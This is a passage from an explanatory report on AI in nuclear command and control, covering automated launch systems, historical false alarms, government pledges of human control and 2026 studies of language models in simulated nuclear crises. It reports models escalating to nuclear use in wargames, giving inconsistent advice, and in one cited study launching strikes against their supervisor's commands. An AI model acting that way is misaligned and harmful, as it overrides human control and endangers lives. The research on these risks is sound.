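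A crew that can launch without an order from shore can also do so without permission, so this solution slightly increases the danger of a rogue launch. It also assumes that submarines stay hidden. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report worries that very advanced AI might find submarines and mobile launchers, although the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such a search. For the United States today, though, submarines seem a much better protection against decapitation than an automatic launch system. A country with a few missiles on land and no submarines would not have this option.

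### Automated threats as a means of coercion

A state might also automate its missiles to get its way in a dispute. Schelling illustrated this tactic with two mountaineers tied to one rope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can move closer to the edge until the other gives in to avoid an accident. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine can pressure an opponent in the same way, by raising the risk of an accidental launch.

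Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such a threat would work. Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, which the United Kingdom, as a NATO member, would have to help resist. In the opening version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. In a later version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. Some participants read that people would control the launch, while others read that AI would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO's action.

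The researchers ran the experiment with 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of the UK Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. The February group read a less dramatic version, which no longer said that a computer would make the final decision in place of Putin. Each MP read both nuclear threats in random order.

| Effect of automation, compared with the same threat under human control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
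|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Lower, but possibly by chance | Lower: about 9 points less support for defying it |
| Estimated chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

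The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. They did not find the automated threat more believable, yet they were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the attacker, or thought a machine would be an easier excuse to give voters. The effect was also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale of support, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 25. Making the threat openly nuclear had a larger effect than automating it. The MPs' opposition to defying Putin rose by 0.39 points when he made an explicit nuclear threat under human control instead of a vague one.

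A real government would also find it difficult to convince its enemies that an automatic system was on. The experiment skipped this step by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that a state is unlikely to publish its launch software, since an enemy could look for weaknesses in it. If automated threats work, states also have a reason to falsely claim to have such a system. A blackmailer would ideally have everyone believe that a machine controlled the launch while people secretly kept control. Enemies would know this and discount the claim, although Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a moderate chance that it was true might make them hesitate.

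### Would leaders give up the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand over nuclear decisions. There are no records of nuclear wars from which a machine could learn to fight one, and an enemy could manipulate its data. Most nuclear targets are also large and chosen in advance, so AI is less useful to armed forces there than in a conventional war, where it can sort through thousands of moving targets. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published for contractors found none about nuclear decisions.

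The main argument against the idea that a state would let a machine launch nuclear weapons is that its leaders would refuse to hand over the decision. Leaders usually trust their own judgement, and this would be the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed giving it to a machine could expect to lose office, and a dictator is even less inclined to share power. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* also predicts that leaders would refuse.

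This argument is convincing for a healthy leader in peacetime, but much less so for a dead hand, which takes over only when the leader is dead, so he gives up no power while he is alive. A dictator who fears a coup may even prefer a machine, because the generals who would otherwise inherit his launch authority are the people he trusts least.

Weaker states may have more reason to automate. Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal to states that are losing ground, and Schwartz and Horowitz mention governments that fear a decapitation strike by a stronger enemy or face defeat in a conventional war. A government that expected to fall within weeks might accept a machine with a 1% chance of disaster a year. Such a government would probably also have less money for testing, and fewer submarines or other ways to survive an attack.

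Rendall and colleagues also acknowledge a more hopeful argument for delegation, that AI might make more rational decisions than people because fear, anger and exhaustion would not distort its judgement. But they warn that a system that is excellent at some tasks may miss things that people grasp at once, that it may learn its designers' prejudices, and that opponents can trick it. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

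The case for a rational machine also conflicts with Schelling's reasoning. Once an attack has happened, retaliation can no longer deter it, so a machine that weighed the consequences might not launch. The commitment works only if the machine does not reconsider. A designer could try to make the machine careful in judging whether an attack is real but inflexible about retaliating if it is. Safety would then depend entirely on the machine's judgement of the evidence, which nobody could correct.

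### What governments have promised

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association collects these statements, which vary a good deal, in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

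| State | What it has said | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human will stay in the loop in all cases, both for informing and for executing the president's decisions | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Human political control at all times, and human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Defence strategy and joint paper, 2022 |
| France | The same words about informing and executing decisions | Joint paper with the US and UK, 2022; noted again in 2026 |
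| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, under strict oversight by the top leadership | Report to the same treaty conference, 2026 |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; humans bear ultimate responsibility for weapons | Statement with the US, 2024; white paper, 2025 |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control | Speech at a disarmament conference, February 2026 |
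| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it | Submission to the United Nations |

The American, British and French wording is the broadest, because it covers the information that reaches a leader, the decision itself and the execution of the order. India's wording covers only decisions. Pakistan endorses a principle without describing its own arrangements. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

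None of these statements is a treaty, and a later government could withdraw any of them. In the best known, from November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political commitment with no definitions, inspections or penalties. New Paradigms Forum calls it "low-hanging fruit", since neither leader wanted to give up the decision. The Trump administration's 2026 report does show that the United States kept its position after the change of president.

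Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 has more legal weight because Congress passed it, but it declares a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action, which is weaker than a ban. That principle concerns how people carry out the president's decisions, so the section barely addresses a machine that shapes the decision beforehand. Congress could repeal the section, and Russia and China get no inspection rights under it.

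The United Nations has produced even fewer binding commitments. Russia and Pakistan submitted their views in response to General Assembly Resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, but such resolutions are recommendations. The Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit in South Korea is also a recommendation. It calls for human control over nuclear decisions, and the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan support it.

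The promises also leave room for an automatic system. A president who set the launch conditions in advance and switched the machine on could say that a person had made the decision. The Pentagon's 2012 definition would rule this out, because it counts a human as "in the loop" only if an operator has to select and authorise specific targets. But the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on any definition. The Arms Control Association finds no active talks between the major powers on how to apply the principle, and the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* makes the same point about the United States, Russia and China.

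Compliance would be harder to check than with most arms control agreements. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but a software change can let a computer that needed a person's approval one day launch without it the next. Schwartz and Horowitz think verification may be impossible. They still favour a binding treaty, with matching laws in each country, because a government that broke it would face worse consequences if spies or defectors exposed the breach. They also suggest that states announce in advance the sanctions they would impose.

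A system that a government kept secret would be the hardest violation to detect. It would not deter anyone abroad, but a leader might want it for the reason Perimeter's designers gave, which was to have private assurance that retaliation would follow.

A promise that a human will make the launch decision also does not stop a machine from misleading that person. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

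## How a machine in control could launch on a false alarm

Even a simple program that worked correctly could start a war if it had sole control of nuclear missiles and applied its launch rule to a false warning. A war that begins because a country mistakes some other event for an attack is called inadvertent. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* gives training exercises, weather and malfunctions as examples of such events, and each has caused at least one serious false alarm. So far, people have recognised every one of these alarms as false before a launch.

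### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian warning command, showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. According to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the source was test software whose simulated attack somehow passed into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. People usually blame a training tape loaded by mistake instead.

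*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, describes how officers recognised the mistake. The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and detected none. Other command posts received some of the sensor data directly, so within a minute their staff could see that it did not match NORAD's display. Officials judged the attack false in under six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD's own assessment took eight. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

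At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, traces the error to a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending attack messages with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

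Bomber crews started their engines while the staff telephoned NORAD, whose sensors showed nothing. The numbers on the command posts' displays followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. A machine reading only one display could not have noticed the disagreement. NORAD couldn't see it either, because it had no display of its own outgoing messages. When engineers reproduced the fault three days later, the crews went back to their aircraft.

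The Soviet case happened on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new satellites. The system reported one American ICBM launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The reflections looked like the hot gas from rocket engines.

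Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that the system gave its warning the highest reliability rating and that readings from other satellites agreed. But Petrov had no confirmation from radar, had spent weeks fixing faults in the main computer, and expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later put the odds of that at 50/50. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

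On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar station detected a scientific rocket that a Norwegian and American team had launched to study the northern lights. The rocket's height and range looked like those of an American Trident submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). A single missile could have been the start of an attack, because a nuclear explosion at high altitude might blind Russian radars. Norway had announced the launch, but no one had told the radar crew. Within minutes, officers saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

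Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects accounts that disagree about how dangerous the rocket alarm was. A former Russian diplomat wrote that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and activated the warning system all the way up to President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, rates the danger 3 out of 10. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the day after. Yeltsin's own public account is weak evidence, because he had a reason to remind the West of his arsenal while his army was doing badly in Chechnya.

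### What a fixed rule would have done

Whether a machine would have launched in these cases depends on its rule. The table compares three simple ones.

| Case | Launch when the warning computers report an attack | Launch only if they report at least ten missiles | Launch only if satellites and radars both detect the attack directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, 1979 | Launch | Launch | No launch |
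| Faulty chip, 1980 | Launch | Launch, once the display showed 200 | No launch |
| Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Launch | No launch | No launch, if only the radar saw it |

The rule that requires both satellites and radars to detect an attack would have prevented all four launches, even in a machine with no intelligence. Much of what the officers knew could also have gone into a program, including Petrov's belief that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand. NORAD added software only after June 1980 to check that its outgoing messages matched the data that went into them.

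Stricter launch rules have drawbacks too. An enemy who knew that the machine ignored attacks of fewer than ten missiles could use nine to destroy the capital. Waiting for radar to confirm an attack uses up much of the time available to respond, and the radars might never confirm an attack that began by destroying them.

Engineers can also fix a known fault more easily than they can predict a new one. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, which GAO, Congress's auditor, expected to prevent a repeat (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). Before the centre opened, test data was mistaken for real data twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The second time, an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Staff caught both errors quickly. GAO warned that no system could cover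 every exception, and in 1985 it reported that false events had not stopped.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Even a very reliable sensor gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

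In 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

A machine that launched at every alarm would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Thirty years is about 10,957 days, so the chance of at least one false launch in that time is

1 − 0.9999<sup>10,957</sup> ≈ 67%

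The chance of a real attack in the same 30 years is only about 1%.

The assumption of one false alarm in 10,000 days, or about one every 27 years, is generous by the standards of 1979. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted four "threat assessment conferences", which are emergency calls that bring in senior commanders, or one every 137 days. If a machine had launched whenever staff called such a conference, and the chance of attack was one in a million a day, only about one launch in 7,000 would have been a response to a real attack. NORAD also held 78 lower-level calls in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America.

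A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Both would then give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. But if 1% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both, joint false alarms would occur about once in a million days, as often as real attacks.

| Arrangement | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of a false launch in 30 years |
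|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 67% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 99% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, with 1% of false alarms shared | 49% | 1.1% |

The shared 1% makes a false launch about 100 times more likely than it would be if the errors were independent. A third sensor would hardly help if the same cause affected it too. In 1979 and 1980 the faults were in computers that handled the data after the sensors had collected it, so adding more sensors to feed those computers would not have helped. The direct links from the sensors to the other command posts exposed the errors.

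The result also depends on the chance of attack, which no sensor measures. If a crisis raised that chance to one in 1,000 a day, an alarm from the single sensor would be real about 91% of the time. American procedure in the Cold War followed similar reasoning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair as saying that NORAD gave intelligence about Soviet intentions the same weight as its satellites or its radars, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, one faulty sensor could therefore have been enough. Officers might even have counted the unexplained failure of a sensor as a sign of attack.

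This is reasonable if the estimate of tension is right. But if the operators exaggerated the danger of war, the machine would too easily mistake a false alarm for an attack, just when such a mistake was most likely to lead to a large war.

### Why the error rates of a learned system are hard to know

A learned system works out the conditions for an alarm from examples, instead of following a fixed rule that people wrote, and there are almost no real examples of a nuclear attack. Aircraft dropped the atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and nobody has ever attacked a country with nuclear missiles. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right on every day of the missile age, so a perfect record on past data doesn't show whether a system would detect an attack.

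Developers could use missile tests and simulated attacks instead. Missile tests show what a launch looks like, but not what hundreds of launches look like while an enemy jams the sensors. Simulations include only what their designers expect in an attack. The 1979 false alarm was a simulated attack, and a system trained on similar simulations might have identified it as a real one with great confidence. Nobody could therefore measure whether a real system achieves the 99% detection rate used in the calculation.

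False alarms are easier to study because they have occurred. Forden and colleagues note that after 1983 Russia gathered more than 15 years of data on natural events that could fool its satellites. Even so, a learned system can fail on inputs unlike its training examples, a weakness that researchers call brittleness. The alignment of sun, clouds and satellite that misled the Soviet system was rare, and the system was new. A learned system with only a year or two of data might have made the same mistake and given it a high confidence score. Data from calm years also gives developers little information about a crisis, when armies move, hold exercises and go on alert.

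Enemies can create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* describes how a state or terrorist group might provoke a war between two other countries by hacking an early-warning system to show a false attack. The calculation above treats false alarms as random accidents, but an attacker would look for a fault that affected both sensors and wait for a crisis to use it. A low error rate in ordinary conditions would therefore offer little reassurance. Hacking could also make leaders distrust a system that showed no attack.

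### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues published the most detailed public estimate of how often false alarms might lead to war between the United States and Russia. In their model, false warnings arrive at random, some become serious enough to reach a leader, and the leader sometimes decides to launch. They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

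One model of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia uses American false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 and assumes that Russia's warning system worked in much the same way. It also assumes that the chance of a crisis between the two countries is at most 6% a year, most likely 2%, and that each crisis would last 13 to 30 days. If leaders might launch on a false alarm even in calm periods, the model gives a median chance of inadvertent war of 0.9% a year and a mean of 2%. If they would do so only in a crisis, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 1%.

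In the version of the model that allows launches in calm periods, the 90% range for the annual risk of inadvertent war is 0.02% to 7%. Over 30 years, a constant annual risk of 0.02% adds up to about 0.6%, and 7% adds up to about 89%. The model therefore doesn't settle whether such a war is a remote possibility or something to expect within a lifetime. The 37 years without an inadvertent war do little to narrow the range, because by the usual statistical test they rule out only annual risks above about 8%.

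The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. For events that had never happened, Barrett and colleagues used a standard formula that starts by treating every probability as equally likely. After *n* opportunities without the event, its average estimate is

1 / (*n* + 2)

They knew of one false alarm that had led a leader to consider launching, the Norwegian rocket. With one alarm and no launch, the formula gives a one-in-three chance that the next such alarm leads to a launch. That figure comes from having almost no data, and we can learn little from it about Yeltsin or any other leader. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, *n* falls to zero and the estimate rises to one in two, but there is also less reason to think that false alarms reach leaders.

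Podvig later said that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory, whereas the model assumes that both countries might launch before any missile landed. If he is right, the Russian part of the estimate is probably too high. Barrett and colleagues suspected they had overestimated the chance of a crisis, but they also warned that the model left out many ways for a war to start, which could make the total too low. Martin Hellman, whose work they used, put the annual chance that deterrence would fail for any reason at around 1%.

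All these figures are for a system in which people decide whether to launch. A machine that launched on every warning that now reaches a leader would turn the one-in-three chance of a launch into a certainty and roughly triple the estimated rate of war. In work written in 2022 and 2023, Rethink Priorities guessed that AI makes nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely, and attributed about 30% of that increase to delegated launch decisions. If the risk without AI were 10%, delegation would raise it to about 10.9%. These numbers are based on judgement, not a model.

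The model by Barrett and colleagues also shows why a fast decision can be dangerous. They assumed that the chance of an alarm still being unexplained after *w* minutes is

e<sup>−*w*/*y*</sup>

where *y* is the average time needed to explain one. If that average is five minutes, a machine that launches after one minute will act while 82% of false alarms are still unexplained. After ten minutes the figure is 14%, and after 20 minutes it is 2%. In the model, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

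### Could a machine do better than people?

People also make fatal mistakes with ambiguous evidence. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defences mistook a Korean airliner for an American spy plane. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, which should have raised doubts, but his commanders ordered him to fire and 269 people died. According to AI Frontiers, leaders short of time tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials raised some of their most dangerous options in the first days and dropped them only after long discussion.

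A machine could stay calm and compare every sensor within seconds. In 1979, a program with direct access to the satellites and radars could have recognised the false alarm faster than the officers did. Luck also played a part in Petrov's 1983 decision, since he was on duty that night to replace a sick colleague.

American officials nevertheless relied on people as the last safeguard. After the chip failure, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that another malfunction might someday cause a false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, thought this too optimistic because officers might have reacted more aggressively if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis.

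These arguments are good reasons to let software reject false alarms, but much weaker reasons to let it launch. If a launch required both a machine and a person to accept the warning, a mistake by one of them would not be enough to start a war. The state would still get most of the benefit of the machine's speed and consistency. It would be more likely to fail to respond to a real attack in time, but that matters less to a country whose submarines can retaliate later.

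A fair comparison would give officers and a machine the same archived sensor data, including the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and simulated attacks that neither had seen. It would have to measure both how often each missed an attack and how often each mistook a false alarm for one. The machine could also run alongside the real warning system for years without being connected to the missiles.

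Such a trial could show that a machine is unsafe much more easily than it could show that it is safe. To show with 95% confidence that a machine would make fewer than one false launch in a million days, engineers would need about three million days, or 8,200 years, without an error. The human record is short too. The four American conferences of 1979 and 1980, Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket add up to six serious alarms, none of which led to a launch. That record is statistically compatible with a chance of launch as high as 39% per alarm. Governments presumably have records of many more alarms, but NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s.

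## What AI models choose in simulated crises and how they could sway human leaders

When a warning system reports incoming missiles, a leader has to decide how to respond. Since 2024, researchers have tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle that decision. The researchers do not suggest that a model should decide whether to launch, and no government is known to use one for that. But officials may ask models for advice, so it matters what the models tend to recommend.

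Rivera and colleagues began this work in 2024 by having five models act as the governments of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or a nuclear strike. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers changed with the details of the scenario. Three experiments from 2026 tested newer models.

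### Payne's crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both players moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The player that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, to represent accidents.

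In 95% of the games (20 of 21), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. In 76% (16 games), at least one side threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the enemy's homeland. Players reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

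| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of its games without one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and its opponent came to expect restraint. On the last turn it chose a wide campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described in its written reasoning as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident rule turned the campaign into all-out war. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because only some scenarios had one. But a president deciding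 on a launch has only minutes, so a model that seems restrained in an unhurried test could still give dangerous advice in a real emergency.

The accident rule also means that a player that never chooses the worst option can still reach it by accident. If each nuclear action has a 10% chance of going further than intended, ten such actions will produce at least one accident about 65% of the time. Accidents of some kind occurred in 86% of Payne's games.

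Eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. After a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The game's rules explain some of this. Players won by gaining territory, and a concession would have lost them some. No victory condition counted civilian deaths. Tactical nuclear weapons damaged both sides' forces but did not end the game, so using them could be a sensible way to win. People told to win under the same rules might also have used them, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

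### 380,000 answers to single questions

Jensen and colleagues asked models for one recommendation at a time. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which real country had to decide and adding sentences that increased the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

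In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of a model's answers, and nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear option each time, an official who asks five times will get that recommendation at least once about 67% of the time. An official who already favoured a nuclear threat could keep asking until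 the model recommended one.

A model that answers consistently can still be unsafe. Of the models tested, Gemini gave the most consistent answers and most often recommended no escalation, in 58% of cases, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%.

Averaged across the models, 31% of recommendations were nuclear when North Korea was making the decision, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic strike was possible raised the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models.

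### The same question in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision. Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called "oranium". Nine rounds have already happened, Alpha has armed its nuclear weapons, and the model chooses Alpha's last move. Beta has none, so a launch guarantees victory and nobody can retaliate. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

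Nine models played three versions in four languages, 30 times each. In the desperate version, only a launch could save Alpha from defeat. In the balanced version, the two sides were evenly matched, and in the dominant version, Alpha was certain to win without a launch.

| Model and version | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, desperate | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
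| Claude Sonnet 4.6, balanced | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, dominant | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desperate | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, balanced | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, dominant | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, dominant | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

The Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese. The other five models launched in at least 68% of runs in every version and language, and GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93%. Other languages sometimes increased launches. In the balanced version, Opus never launched in English but launched in 30% of runs in Portuguese. In the dominant version, French and Portuguese nearly doubled Gemini Pro's launches.

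Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt in the dominant version, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. But telling the model to write out an analysis in English had itself raised the rate from 40% to 93%, almost as large a change as switching the reasoning from English to Japanese.

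It is unclear why Japanese has this effect. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Claude's reasoning in Japanese did mention moral costs more often, although the models almost never mentioned Hiroshima. In the dominant version in English, Claude launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The association is strong, but the moral language may accompany the decision without causing it. Another Claude model translated the prompts, so some of the effect could come from the translation, but that could hardly explain the results with an English prompt or those from Gemini.

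### Why the results look so different

All three experiments tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions, and launched in almost all of Touchent's runs. Because the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the tests.

Payne and Touchent gave the models a contest to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation and did not score it. Touchent designed the game so that launching was the best move. A model that launches there has followed its instructions and ignored what the instructions left out. That is worrying in an adviser, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act in a war in which the enemy can shoot back.

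The researchers also counted different things. Payne recorded whether anyone used nuclear weapons at any point in a game, and an average game had about 16 turns and therefore 32 decisions. Even if each decision had only an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one player would use nuclear weapons in

1 − 0.98<sup>32</sup> ≈ 48%

of games. To reach Payne's 95%, each decision would need a chance of about 9%. Counting by game can therefore make a fairly rare choice look common, though it does not account for the whole difference. Jensen's range of 8% to 23% is not a rate of nuclear use either, because it consists almost entirely of threats.

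Using real countries in the simulations may also change the models' answers. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers in which China was making the decision and found that a quarter referred to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Payne's invented states, Alpha and Beta, have no such policies. Their leaders and arsenals were modelled loosely on the Cold War, and the briefings called one of the leaders unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures.

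### What such games can show about a real system

These experiments are good evidence against assuming that a model will be reliably cautious. Some models changed their recommendations when they were given a deadline or an extra sentence, asked in another language, or simply asked again. A supplier's report that a model never recommended a launch in one test therefore does not show how the model would behave in a crisis.

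The games cannot show how often a deployed system would recommend a nuclear strike, because such a system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and officers would question it. Jensen and colleagues say that each configured system needs its own tests. The three experiments also do not show whether a human adviser would do better, because none of them compared the models with people facing the same questions. All the models now have successors, which may behave differently.

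Models may also disobey an order not to launch. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in simulations. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. Such disobedience would matter most in a machine with the authority or ability to launch. A model that only advises leaders cannot launch against their orders, but it can still persuade them.

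### AI in nuclear command systems in 2026

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command system while its armed forces adopt AI elsewhere. In August 2026, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said that this modernisation includes integrating AI and autonomous systems (Salem, *STRATCOM*). The Pentagon also has a strategy for connecting all its sensors and commanders in one network, with AI organising the incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into this network. Information from a conventional war, including any errors in it, could then reach nuclear commanders faster.

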